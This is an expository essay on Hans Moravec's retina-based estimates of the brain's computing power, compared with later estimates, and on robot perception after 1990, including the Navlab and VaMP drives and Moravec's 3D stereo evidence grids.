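In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the human retina does the equivalent of a billion computer operations a second, and the whole brain 10 trillion. In 1998 he kept the figure for the retina and raised the one for the brain to 100 trillion. He now started from a piece of nervous tissue whose job physiologists could describe, and worked out how much computing a robot vision program would need to do the same job, whereas in 1976 he had guessed how many operators the visual cortex applies.

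The robots of the 1980s couldn't provide an estimate of the computing power that perception needs, because their builders had chosen tasks that needed only a little vision. A retina, by contrast, processes the whole picture, whatever the person or animal is looking for.

### What the retina computes

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that turns the image from the lens into signals on the million fibres of the optic nerve. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) explained that he chose it for his estimate because it lies at the edge of the brain, where physiologists can study it even in living animals, and because its function is straightforward compared with the rest of the brain. Robot vision programs also did similar operations, which gave him "a rough conversion factor" between nerve tissue and computer instructions.

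Light-sensitive cells pass their signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways, so a typical ganglion cell responds to the difference between the light on a small spot and the light around it.

Suppose a ganglion cell multiplies the brightness of one pixel by 8 and subtracts the brightness of the eight pixels around it. On a surface with a uniform brightness of 50, the result is 400 − 400 = 0. If the three pixels on the left are black, with a brightness of 0, the result is 400 − 250 = 150, and the cell signals an edge. Other ganglion cells respond to changes over time. Moravec therefore described the output of the retina as a million edge and motion detections.

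Moravec's choice of the retina has held up well. Markus Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, wrote that research on the retina has reached "a remarkable state of completion", which he considered unique in the study of neural systems. In the model he described, each bipolar cell takes a weighted sum of the light over a small area and a short time. A ganglion cell then adds up the outputs of many bipolar cells, but the connections from the bipolar cells to the ganglion cell block or weaken negative values.

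Blocking negative values lets the ganglion cell respond to detail that a simple average would erase. If a pattern of fine stripes gives one bipolar cell a value of +10 and its neighbour −10, a plain sum is 0, but the sum with the negative value blocked is 10. Meister explained that the same model, with different weights, accounts for many of the responses that had once puzzled physiologists. Vision programs in 1988 also commonly used weighted sums and thresholds.

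### A billion operations a second

Moravec multiplied three numbers:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 pictures a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

In 1991 Moravec compared this to the power of a Cray 2, one of the leading supercomputers of the time.

The figure of a million detections is the most reliable of the three, because it comes from counting nerve fibres. The figure of ten pictures a second is on the low side, since people can see a bright light flicker several times faster. Moravec had set fast flicker aside in 1976, attributing it to special operators.

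The number of instructions per detection depends on how much of the picture each detection uses, and 100 is a reasonable figure between a small detector and a large one. The 3 by 3 calculation above needs nine fetches from memory, a multiplication, eight subtractions and a few more instructions to store the result and move to the next pixel, perhaps 25 in all. Comparing the result with the previous picture to detect motion would add a few more. A detector that uses 15 by 15 pixels has 225 numbers to fetch and add, so a simple program would need more than 450 instructions.

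The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did a similar calculation in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, soon after the book came out. He also allowed 100 steps for each detection, counting them as additions, but assumed the retina repeats them 100 times a second, and so got 10 billion additions a second. His agreement with Moravec on the 100 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because he took his figures from a private communication with Tom Binford, whom Moravec had thanked in the 1976 essay.

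### The unit cost since 1976

Moravec's 1976 timing for a high-pass filter, at least 10 seconds for 65,536 pixels on the KA-10, comes to about 100 instructions per pixel at Earnest's speed for that machine, or 150 at the microsecond per instruction that Moravec assumed. The 1988 retina estimate therefore uses nearly the same number of instructions per pixel as the 1976 estimate, and the same number of pixels and pictures, so the two differ mainly in the last step.

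| | 1976 | 1988 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions per pixel for one operator | 100 to 150 | 100 | 100 |
| One operator on 10 million pixels a second | 1 to 1.5 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Multiplied by | 1,000 operators | 10,000 retinas | 100,000 retinas |
| Result, in instructions a second | 1 to 1.5 trillion for vision, or a sixteenth of that if the program skips work | 10 trillion for the brain | 100 trillion for the brain |

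The 1976 result covers only vision, while the 1998 result covers the whole brain. Moravec wrote in 1976 that vision takes about a billion of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Multiplying that year's figure by 100 gives 100 to 150 trillion for the whole brain, about what he published in 1998.

The Cart's interest operator seems to contradict Moravec's figure of 100 instructions for the retina. It took 75 milliseconds per picture on the KL-10, using a half-size copy of 120 by 128 pixels. Earnest rated the KL-10 at 2.5 MIPS and Moravec later rated it at 1.5, so the operator used between 7 and 12 instructions per pixel, roughly a tenth of Moravec's figure.

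The interest operator only had to rank small windows of one still picture and keep about 30 of them, so crude sums were enough. Its time did not include making the half-size copy. The retina has to deliver a graded signal at a million points, compare each point with a wider neighbourhood, and respond to changes since the previous moment. A program that did all this would need more instructions per pixel, though judging by the interest operator, a skilled programmer could probably do parts of it in far fewer than 100.

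### From the retina to the brain

In 2004 Moravec recalled that in *Mind Children* he had scaled up from the retina by neuron count and estimated that the brain needs 10 trillion operations a second, 10,000 times the retina's figure. But by the counts he gave in 1998, 100 billion neurons in the brain and 100 million in the retina, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons, which would lower the estimate to 1 trillion.

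He didn't explain the extra factor of ten, but there is a sensible way to reach it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), Baccus, a Stanford neurobiologist who models the retina, estimated that it has about 100 million light-sensitive cells and something like 10 million others. The light-sensitive cells can fairly be left out, because a television camera supplies its brightness readings without any computing. Dividing 100 billion neurons by 10 million gives 10,000. A brain of a trillion neurons, the most that Merkle allowed, would give the same ratio.

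Readers could also disagree about the units of the book's figure for a human-equivalent robot. In *Building a brain, revisited*, a post to an online discussion group, Nagle (1990) read it as 100 trillion bits a second. He assumed that each arithmetic operation produces 64 bits, which would reduce the requirement to about 1.6 trillion operations a second.

For the 1998 figure, Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume instead of by number of neurons. He did this because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, which he took to mean that each does more work. He put the brain's volume at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the retina's, and so estimated its computing power at 100 trillion operations a second.

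Moravec's ratio of 100,000 between the volumes of the brain and the retina is too high. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume would be at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. The brain would be 30,000 times as large as a retina of exactly that size, and a ratio of 100,000 would require a retina less than a third of that size. The real human retina covers about 11 square centimetres. If it is between a quarter and half a millimetre thick, its volume is roughly 0.3 to 0.55 cubic centimetres, and the brain is only about 2,700 to 5,500 times as large.

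| Way of scaling up | Brain compared with retina | Operations a second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 1,000 times | 1 trillion |
| Neurons without light-sensitive cells | 10,000 times | 10 trillion, the 1988 figure |
| Volume, by Moravec's ratio | 100,000 times | 100 trillion, the 1998 figure |
| Volume, with a retina of 11 square centimetres | 2,700 to 5,500 times | 3 to 5 trillion |

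With the retina's area corrected, Moravec's new method gives a lower estimate than his old one. He wanted a higher figure because neurons in the brain are larger than those in the retina, but most of the increase came from underestimating the retina's size.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec restated the estimate as 50,000 MIPS per gram of brain. For 1,500 grams this comes to 75 million MIPS, which he rounded to almost 100 million. At that rate a retina worth 1,000 MIPS would weigh a fiftieth of a gram, so the same error remains. He called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation" that would have to do until something better came along.

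The 1998 figure also implies that the average neuron in the brain performs a hundred times as many operations per second as one in the retina. A billion operations per second divided among the retina's 100 million neurons is 10 each, while 100 trillion divided among the brain's 100 billion is 1,000 each. Such a difference is possible, since neurons in the cortex can have tens of thousands of inputs, but Moravec had no measurement of it.

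One of Moravec's two cross-checks used Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so its speed was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and counted the near-equal match as support for his estimate.

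But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, so any estimate of the brain's computing power would pass this test with a suitable value for his efficiency. That value would be about 1/3 for the 1988 estimate and 1/300 for an estimate ten times the 1998 one. Chess programs also improved. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a PC, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining about 8 million positions a second, 25 times fewer than Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, Kramnik's efficiency would be about 1/800.

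Moravec's other cross-check used memory. He assumed that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each holds about a byte. That makes 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each of his 100 million MIPS, the ratio computer buyers usually preferred. The match depends on rounded guesses, though, and Merkle put the number of synapses ten times higher. Moravec also pointed out that the ratio comes from people wanting computers to respond at human speed, and that machines for other purposes depart widely from it.

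### Forty kinds of output

A critic on Serendip Studio objected that Moravec had counted only the instructions a serial computer needs for one of the retina's many tasks. The critic preferred to count neurons, guessing "for fun" that there are a trillion, each handling a million signals a second. The page gives the product as 10¹⁸ MIPS, but it is actually 10¹⁸ instructions a second, which is a million times less. A neuron also can't send a million signals a second. Its limit is nearer 1,000, and with the usual estimate of 100 billion neurons, the same calculation gives 100 trillion instructions a second, which is also Moravec's figure.

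The point about many tasks is stronger than the arithmetic. Meister counted about 40 types of ganglion cell, each with its own circuit leading back to the light-sensitive cells. The optic nerve therefore carries about 40 differently filtered pictures, each with fewer than a million pixels. Each fibre belongs to only one type, so the total stays at a million fibres and the computation isn't multiplied by 40. A program would have to run 40 kinds of filter, but each only at the places where that type has cells.

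Each output could still take far more than 100 instructions to compute. A ganglion cell that pools many bipolar cells, each with its own filter and threshold, does more than the 3 by 3 example. Some amacrine cells carry out separate motion calculations in different branches. The retina also adjusts its sensitivity enormously between dim and bright light. This takes complicated chemistry in the cell, but according to Baccus, software can imitate the adjustment fairly easily.

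### Cheaper ways to do the same work

Other considerations lower the figure. A running average, for example, needs only 10 or 20 instructions per pixel. If clever code reduced the whole job to 10 instructions per detection, matching the retina would take 100 MIPS, about 40 times the speed of the KL-10 by Earnest's rating. So even if Moravec's estimate were ten times too high, the Cart's computer would still have fallen far short of a retina.

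However, a robot does not have to do everything a retina does. McCarthy had called in 1976 for a larger discount for operators that a program can skip. The retina estimate includes no such discount, because the retina works on all parts of the picture at once. Dickmanns's van ignored more than 90% of each picture and drove at 96 km/h. The estimate of a billion operations is for general early vision, which a particular robot may not need.

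Moravec wrote in 1998 that a general-purpose computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine built for one task. At chess, Deep Blue's special chips did the work of 3 million MIPS, while its general-purpose part could do only a thousand MIPS. Kareem Zaghloul reproduced the activity of the retina's five layers of cells on a chip by repeating one small circuit across the chip's surface, according to Scientific American.

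Such a chip does the work of the billion instructions with far fewer resources, but it does only that job. Moravec replied that tasks usually change during research, and that researchers can then reprogram a general-purpose computer but must replace a special-purpose machine. His figures are for general-purpose computers running efficient programs, and they would be too high for anyone who already knew exactly which circuits to build.

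### Whether cortex resembles retina

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith surveyed methods of estimating the brain's computing power, after consulting more than 30 experts. He called Moravec's approach the functional method, which takes a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already approximate and scales up the computing power they use to estimate the whole brain's. Carlsmith gave it less weight than estimates based on how neurons work. He was unsure how much computing the retina's job takes and how well the retina represents the rest of the brain.

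Baccus described the main differences between the retina and the cortex. Signals in the retina run mostly one way, from the light-sensitive cells to the optic nerve, while regions of the cortex send many signals back to each other. These loops may make the timing of signals matter to within perhaps a thousandth of a second. If so, a model that tracks only average firing rates over a hundredth of a second would miss timing that matters. Cortical neurons also have many more inputs than retinal neurons.

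Baccus also thought the cortex probably does many of the same kinds of computation as the retina, such as adjusting to changes in its input and coding that input efficiently. Researchers had found parallels between the layers of image-recognising neural networks and the layers of the visual cortex. Asked whether modelling a neuron in the cortex would take about as much computing as modelling one in the retina, Baccus answered "maybe", and he thought one might expect scaling by volume to work. This supports Moravec's reasoning in 1998, but not his measurement of the retina.

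Moravec's defence, in *Ripples and Puddles*, was that neurons everywhere seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. Evolution would be unlikely to keep large amounts of idle tissue, since it uses energy. But neurons that are equally busy may still be doing something quite unlike edge detection.

### Matching output or simulating tissue

The largest disagreements come from people estimating different things. Moravec wanted a program that produces the same output as a piece of brain by any efficient means, while others want to simulate the neurons themselves, which takes far more computing power.

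Writing for the Foresight Institute in 2009, J. Storrs Hall calculated that 100 billion neurons with up to 10,000 connections each, firing up to 100 times a second, make 10¹⁷ operations a second. He rounded this down to 10¹⁶ because the brain doesn't run at full capacity. He associated that figure, a hundred times Moravec's of 1998, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected to copy the brain's wiring at some fairly low level. Hall also reported that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, repeatedly insisted that existing computers were adequate. Hall's own best guess for the computing power an artificial mind needs was near Moravec's.

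Merkle found the same gap with two other methods. Counting synapses gave him about 10¹⁶ operations a second. Dividing the brain's energy supply of 10 watts by the energy a nerve impulse uses to travel one millimetre gave at most 2 × 10¹⁵. Scaling up from the retina gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴. The gap did not surprise him, because an addition that helps detect an edge is a more powerful step than one synapse passing on one impulse.

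Sejnowski and Churchland (1993), in *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience*, estimated that a bee's brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second, a figure they called rough and conservative. Moravec estimated in 1976 that a bee has a million neurons, which at his later rate of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron implies a billion instructions a second. Sejnowski and Churchland's figure is 10,000 times higher and equals Moravec's 1988 estimate for a human.

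Moravec agreed in 1998 that 1,000 instructions a second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate was for programs that imitate whole assemblies of about a thousand neurons. In *Ripples and Puddles* he wrote that simulating every neuron takes more computing, perhaps a lot more, but doesn't require inventing efficient algorithms if good models of neurons and a wiring diagram are available. Programs that imitate larger assemblies take less computing but are harder to find. He acknowledged that an even more abstract program might reach human intelligence on existing computers, but thought that devising it might be superhumanly difficult.

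This reply is sound, but it makes the estimate depend on programmers finding an efficient program for each part of the brain, as they had for edge detection. By 1998 they had not found such programs for most of the brain.

Carlsmith's report includes an extreme example of how much computing power the other approach can require. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, and Carlsmith calculated that running it would take about 20 billion operations a second. For 100 billion neurons, the total is 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, 20 million times Moravec's figure. When the researchers left out the effect of one type of receptor, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough.

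Carlsmith didn't treat this as strong evidence, partly because a thorough search might find a smaller network. He also noted that predicting something can take a lot of computing even if the thing itself does little useful computing, as when a supercomputer predicts a hurricane. He then showed that some extra detail adds few operations. A simple model neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold needs about 1,010 operations. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own threshold, raises this only to 1,120.

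Carlsmith thought that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second was a plausible range for matching the brain's performance, and that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. He stressed that there was no consensus, and that his background was in philosophy. Moravec's 1988 figure is at the bottom of this range, and his 1998 figure is a tenth of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵.

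### Neural networks that copy the retina

By 2020 researchers could infer the filters a ganglion cell applies from recordings rather than guess them. Baccus and his colleagues recorded the signals of ganglion cells while showing a retina natural scenes, then trained a neural network to predict those signals. The network's input is 40 successive pictures of 50 by 50 pixels, taken 10 milliseconds apart. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum over 15 by 15 pixels in all 40 pictures, which requires 9,000 multiplications and as many additions. A second layer combines the first layer's results, and a final step combines the second layer's results into the predicted signal of one cell.

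According to Open Philanthropy's notes, the network needs about 197 million arithmetic operations for each 10 milliseconds, or 20 billion a second, to predict a single ganglion cell. Many cells can share the two main layers, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only 22.4 billion operations a second, or about 9 million a second per cell. If that figure per cell held for a million cells, a whole retina would take 9 trillion operations a second, 9,000 times Moravec's figure. A factor of 10 comes from updating 100 times a second instead of 10, and the remaining factor of 900 comes from using about 90,000 operations per output, where Moravec allowed 100.

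Much of this is probably avoidable. If each first-layer filter is a fixed spatial pattern multiplied by a fixed time course, the program could apply the spatial pattern once to each new picture, store the result, and combine the last 40 results. That would take 225 + 40 = 265 multiplications instead of 9,000. The other layers would need as much computation as before, so the total for 2,500 cells would fall only about fivefold. Baccus expected that researchers could also simplify the networks by building in some of the retina's known mechanisms.

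He also suggested a leaner design, with roughly one filter and threshold for each cell of the retina. If 10 million of these units each multiply and add 50 inputs 100 times a second, the total is 100 billion operations a second. The 50 is an illustrative guess. The table multiplies each of these figures by 10,000, the ratio used in the 1988 estimate.

| Basis for the retina | Operations a second, retina | Operations a second, brain |
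|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 100 instructions ten times a second | 10⁹ | 10¹³ |
| Merkle, 100 additions 100 times a second | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| One simple unit per cell, 50 inputs each | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁵ |
| Baccus's network, extended to a million cells | 9 × 10¹² | 9 × 10¹⁶ |

The networks don't yet do everything a retina does. Their predictions matched a cell's response to a scene about 85 to 90% as well as the cell's responses to repeated showings of that scene matched each other. The group had not checked whether the networks reproduced the relations between different cells' signals, and had done little testing in dim light. Baccus added that such scores ignore what a signal means, and that a model that misses a tiger in the bushes has failed badly even though its score may barely change. Still, he thought full models of the retina's responses to natural scenes were close, and that scaled-up versions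 of these small networks would probably be adequate.

Later work supports the need for more than simple filters. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, reports that linear models are often insufficient, that moving natural scenes seem to require networks of at least three layers, and that deep networks are the most successful models so far. Deep networks are also harder to interpret. *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* (2025) describes an attempt to rebuild the network that Baccus's group had published in 2023. The rebuilt network fell short of the published results at first, because the publication left out some details, and came very close only after changes to its design and training.

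Computing power no longer limits this research. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) gives training times of under 20 minutes for a model of mouse retina cells and under 16 hours for marmoset retina cells, each on a single graphics processor. The larger processor, an Nvidia A100, is rated at about 20 trillion operations a second, which in theory is enough to run even the more demanding 9-trillion version of a whole human retina.

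### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent figures for the whole brain are mostly higher than Moravec's, and few researchers now start from the retina. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The lower figure is the product of 86 billion neurons, 1,000 firings a second and 1,000 operations per firing. Few neurons fire nearly that often. At five firings a second, a more typical rate in the cortex, the same calculation gives about 4 × 10¹⁴, four times Moravec's 1998 figure.

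*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as a convenient unit of measurement and puts the range in the literature at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It says the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer" because it depends on which events in a neuron count as operations. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) quotes a much wider range from 2008, 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, for simulating a brain at different levels of detail. It expects no precise figure until researchers agree on how faithful a simulation has to be.

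## Three-dimensional grids and robot perception after 1990

Moravec wrote in *Robots, After All* (2003) that research robots had about 1 MIPS of computing power for decades, then 10, 100 and finally 1,000 MIPS during the 1990s. If slow computers had been holding robots back, robots should have improved quickly in those years, and Moravec thought they had. He pointed to long motorway drives and to his own new program, which built detailed three-dimensional maps from pictures. Both used new methods as well as much faster computers than the Cart's.

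### Across America and across Germany

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States in a 1990 Pontiac minivan called Navlab 5. According to Jochem's recollections, published in Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015), the van steered itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2% of the way. The two researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

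In 1998 Moravec used these trips as his example of what 100 MIPS can do, the next level above the 10 MIPS he assigned to the early self-driving vans. The computer on the trips was probably slower than 100 MIPS. Jochem remembered a single machine equivalent to a 486DX2, a PC processor that ran at about 50 MIPS in its common 66 MHz version. *Rise of the Robots*, an article apparently by Moravec, describes a 25-MIPS laptop. Either figure is at least ten times the speed of the KL-10 that drove the Cart.

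The software had also just changed. Pomerleau's earlier program, ALVINN, was a neural network that learned to steer from examples of human driving. By late 1994 he had taken it about as far as it would go. He thought of a better approach while driving down the Rocky Mountains in a snowstorm, dropped ALVINN, and wrote a replacement called RALPH between January and about May 1995. RALPH found the road from lane markings, oil spots, kerbs and ruts in the snow, so it could work without painted lines. In his account, Jochem credits the new program for the improvement and does not mention a faster computer.

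The German drive is better evidence for Moravec. In November 1995 Dickmanns's group drove a Mercedes saloon called VaMP from Munich to Odense in Denmark. The car controlled its speed as well as its steering for more than 1,600 km, usually at 80 to 130 km/h and once at 180. According to *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a page on the group's website, the longest stretch without a human taking over was about 160 km. The car made more than 400 lane changes, but the safety driver had to start each one because no camera covered the traffic behind.

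Dickmanns's group had just moved from transputers, processors designed to work in linked groups, to PowerPC 601 processors that were each about ten times as fast. Behringer, Fürst and colleagues (1996) credited high-performance computers with raising the vision system's performance and robustness to a new level. Dickmanns had been predicting and checking lane edges since the 1980s, when his van drove on an empty motorway with about 9 MIPS. The 1995 car drove in traffic, so the faster processors seem to have made a harder task possible for this group.

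However, the drive exposed six weaknesses. The group wanted a wider view nearby, stereo vision, a stronger telephoto lens, colour, and more robust tracking of edges and corners. Above all, it wanted a system that could detect its own errors at every level, from finding features to deciding what to do. Some of these improvements would need more computing power, but a faster processor alone could not enable the system to detect its own errors.

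### From a stereo match to a ray of evidence

Moravec had meanwhile returned to the occupancy grid, this time in three dimensions. A flat map merges different heights, so a tabletop and the floor under it share a cell. He therefore thought flat maps gained little from cells smaller than about 10 cm, while a three-dimensional map could usefully have cells of 1 cm. *Robot Spatial Perception by Stereoscopic Vision and 3D Evidence Grids* (Moravec, 1996) described a program that filled such a map from ordinary pictures.

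The pictures came from two cameras fixed 15.6 cm apart on a bar. Somebody carried them on a tripod round one end of an office and took 20 pairs of pictures from points about 50 cm apart. The program used a board of spots, as for the Cart, to correct every picture for lens distortion, so that a point in one picture of a pair appeared on the same row in the other.

For each pair, the program divided the picture into windows of 8 by 8 pixels and measured how much the brightness varied from side to side in each. It kept a window if it scored above the average of its eight neighbours. This gave about 2,500 features per pair, compared with about 30 for the Cart. The features included vertical edges, which the Cart's interest operator had rejected because a match could be placed too high or too low along them. This program searched along a single row, which prevented that error.

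The correlator compared a patch of 7 by 7 pixels around each feature with every permitted position along the row. At each position it subtracted the patches' average brightness and calculated the typical remaining difference, *m*, in steps of grey. An ordinary stereo program would keep the position with the smallest *m* and discard the rest. Moravec's program kept up to four good positions and gave each a weight proportional to

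exp(−m/C)

where C is a constant between about 0.5 and 2. The program then scaled the weights to add up to 1. Suppose C is 1 and two positions have differences of 1 and 2 steps. Their weights are 0.37 and 0.14 before scaling, and 0.73 and 0.27 after it. With C at 0.5, the better match would get 0.88.

This was useful because many features have several plausible matches. In one example, the black edge of a chair matched at least four places in the other picture. The program did not have to choose between them, because later pictures from other positions could show which match was correct.

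Each position corresponded to a distance, and for each distance the program added two rays to the grid, one from each camera. It added a small negative number to every cell along the ray from the camera almost to the feature, because the camera must have been looking through empty space. It added a larger positive number around the feature. It scaled both numbers by the match's weight. The numbers were logarithms of odds, as in the later sonar maps.

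The positive part of the ray had to be as long as the uncertainty in the distance, which the program calculated from an error of one pixel in the match. If the corrected pictures were 768 pixels wide, like the originals, an object 3 metres away would shift by about 35 pixels between the cameras, and a one-pixel error would change its estimated distance by about 9 cm, or four cells. At 6 metres the same error would change the estimate by about 35 cm. The program divided the positive evidence by the volume it covered, so that a distant match counted less in each cell.

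Between 20% and 50% of the distances were wrong. The map could tolerate these errors because correct matches from different camera positions added evidence to the same cells, while most wrong matches were scattered.

### A thousand times the work

The three-dimensional grid covered 6 by 6 by 2 metres with 256 × 256 × 64 cells, or about 4.2 million. Moravec had expected a grid of this kind to need a thousand times as much computing as a flat one. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical year at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company, intending to run early experiments on its CM-5. After seven months of work, he had a program that was about a hundred times faster than he had expected and ran on an ordinary workstation.

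Most of the hundredfold gain came from three changes:

- The evidence from nearly any distance sensor is roughly the same all the way round its line of sight. The program could therefore store it as a flat table and spin it around that line, instead of storing and rotating a solid block. Moravec estimated that the straightforward method would have been at least 10 times as expensive.
- A cone of evidence fills only a quarter of the box around it, so skipping the empty corners saved a factor of 4.
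- A better compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, gave a factor of 2.5.

These factors multiply to 100. None of them required a faster computer, although the compiler depended on the technology of its time. On a 25-MIPS workstation in 1992, the program could add 4,000 narrow rays a second to a grid of 2 million cells. A 100-MIPS machine in 1996 did this four times as fast.

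The table gives Moravec's timings for one pair of pictures on that machine, with the number of instructions they imply.

| Step | Seconds at 100 MIPS | Millions of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting two pictures | 0.2 | 20 |
| Choosing about 2,500 features | 0.1 | 10 |
| Matching them | 0.9 | 90 |
| Adding the rays to the grid | 0.7 to 2.5 | 70 to 250 |
| Total | 1.9 to 3.7 | 190 to 370 |

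At 2.5 MIPS, the KL-10 would have needed about 1.25 to 2.5 minutes to run the same number of instructions. Instructions on the two machines are only roughly comparable, but this is far less than the 10 to 15 minutes the Cart spent on each lurch, so the speed of its computer would not have ruled out a dense map.

A PDP-10 would have had too little memory for the program. The grid used two bytes per cell, or about 8 megabytes, which is seven times as much as a PDP-10 program could address. The pictures and everything else took another 8 megabytes. Memory still limited the program in 1996. Moravec calculated that halving the cell width would add only about 50% to the running time but would expand the grid to 64 megabytes, and that half-centimetre cells would need a gigabyte. His belief that hardware was the limit therefore holds up better for memory than for speed, at least for this kind of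 map.

Small changes to the matching also greatly affected the results. The office had a plain grey carpet that the program could detect only from faint smudges, so Moravec used the number of occupied cells at floor level as a quick test of quality. The full program found about 11,000. The number fell to 4,000 when he left out the step that subtracts each patch's average brightness, and to 7,000 when he rounded the averages from 16 bits to 8.

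Another change let the program reject a position without a full comparison if the two patches differed too much in average brightness. In a preliminary test, this removed about half of the comparisons and cut the errors on 20 high-contrast patches from six to four.

### What the maps showed

The finished office map had about 90,000 occupied cells, 1.5 million empty ones and 2.5 million unknown. It showed the star-shaped bases of two office chairs, the curve of their armrests, small objects on the shelves of an open cabinet, and a raincoat whose wrinkles made it easy to match. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) printed a similar map beside one of the Cart's from 1979, which was a scatter of dots. Each map was made from about forty pictures.

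The new map also had large gaps. Doors and plain walls appeared only sparsely, because the correlator had little to match on them. Horizontal edges were missing, because every patch along one looks the same. The Cart had failed on blank cardboard for much the same reason that the new program failed on walls, even though the new program ran on a computer 40 times as fast.

A second test used 59 pairs of pictures of an 8-metre-square laboratory. The number of cells stayed the same, so each one covered more space and the map lost detail. The detail returned when the program used the same pictures to map only a cubic metre around a chair, with cells of less than 1 cm.

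Moravec judged the results "abundantly adequate" for very reliable navigation, but he did so by eye, and no robot had used them. The camera positions were also fairly accurate, to within a fraction of a centimetre. The aim could be off by more than a degree, an error that shifts a point 3 metres away by about 5 cm, or two cells. A moving robot would have larger errors and would first have to work out where it was by matching one map to another.

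### Learning from colour

The program had a dozen or so settings that controlled the shape and strength of the rays, and in 1996 Moravec had chosen them by hand. For the sonar maps, a program had tuned such settings by comparing the resulting maps with a correct map of a corridor that people had drawn, but nobody could draw a correct map of an office when the map had millions of cells. Several weeks of trying to score the maps by how solid they looked failed, because some measures pushed the program towards an empty map and others towards one full of noise.

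The solution was to use the colours in the pictures, which the program had ignored when building the map. Carnegie Mellon University's *3D Maps, Color Learning* dates the working version to 1999. The program projected each picture onto the occupied cells, as if from a slide projector at the camera's position, so each cell received a colour from every picture in which it was visible. A cell that was really part of a red cabinet received red every time, but a cell wrongly placed in empty air received red from one position and white from another, depending on what was behind it. A missing cell also caused errors, because its colour fell on whatever was farther back. The program tried different settings and kept those that made the colours within each cell most alike.

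This worked without any correct map, but it rewarded only accuracy that could be checked against the camera images. *DARPA MARS program research progress* (Moravec, 2001), one of his reports to the US defence research agency that paid for the work, described some odd results. At first, the best settings made the program treat the whole room as solid and use the pictures to carve out the empty parts. Horizontal shelves therefore appeared in the map, although the cameras had never measured them. After Moravec gave the program more settings to adjust, it filled a metre or two of space behind every point it had measured. The maps looked right from where the cameras had been, but there was "a meter of occupied roughness" behind every object.

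He traced these faults mostly to the pictures, which he had collected in 1996 for a simpler purpose. In May 2001 his group took a new set along a 10-metre L-shaped hallway decorated with plants, furniture and mannequins. They used three cameras in a triangle, so that the program could match edges running in any direction, and a light that projected a pattern onto blank walls. They took more than 600 pictures, facing four directions at each stop, and knew the camera positions to within 2 mm. In training, they also used two overhead views to penalise errors that the program left in places hidden from the lower cameras.

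### Better maps, slower program

Moravec (2002), in *DARPA MARS program research progress*, reported that the new program matched up to 10,000 features in each three-camera view and built a map of 512 × 512 × 128 cells, about 33 million. Around 90% of the distances were correct, and the inside of the map looked like a photograph in many places.

At first, fewer than half of the program's distances had been correct. The careful calibration still left errors of one or two pixels, and these hurt the matching more with three cameras than with two, because a match had to be good in both of the other pictures at the same position. Moravec made the program search up to two pixels to each side of the expected path, after which more than 90% of the matches on the carpet were right. The correlation then took five times as much computation.

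The version that made the best maps took 11 seconds per view on a 1,000 MHz Macintosh processor, including 10 seconds for matching. In 2003 Moravec wrote that with 1,000 MIPS the program "digests over a glimpse per second". That fits the 1996 program, which needed at most 370 million instructions per pair of pictures, but not the 11-second version, unless it had become much faster by then. In 2002 he had expected to move the matching onto the processor's AltiVec unit, which does the same arithmetic on several numbers at once.

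The improvement since 1996 came from new equipment and methods (the third camera, the patterned light and the colour learning), more memory for the larger grid, and more speed for the wider search and extra features. If the Macintosh executed about one instruction per clock cycle, the new program used roughly 1 million instructions on each feature, compared with at most 150,000 in 1996. Moravec didn't test the changes one at a time, except to show that the learned settings beat reasonable hand-chosen ones.

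When a near corner partly hid a far wall, the matching often gave a distance between the two and placed an obstacle in the middle of the open hallway. This fault remained, and more computing would not obviously have fixed it. Moravec planned to have the program check each new match against the existing map before accepting it.

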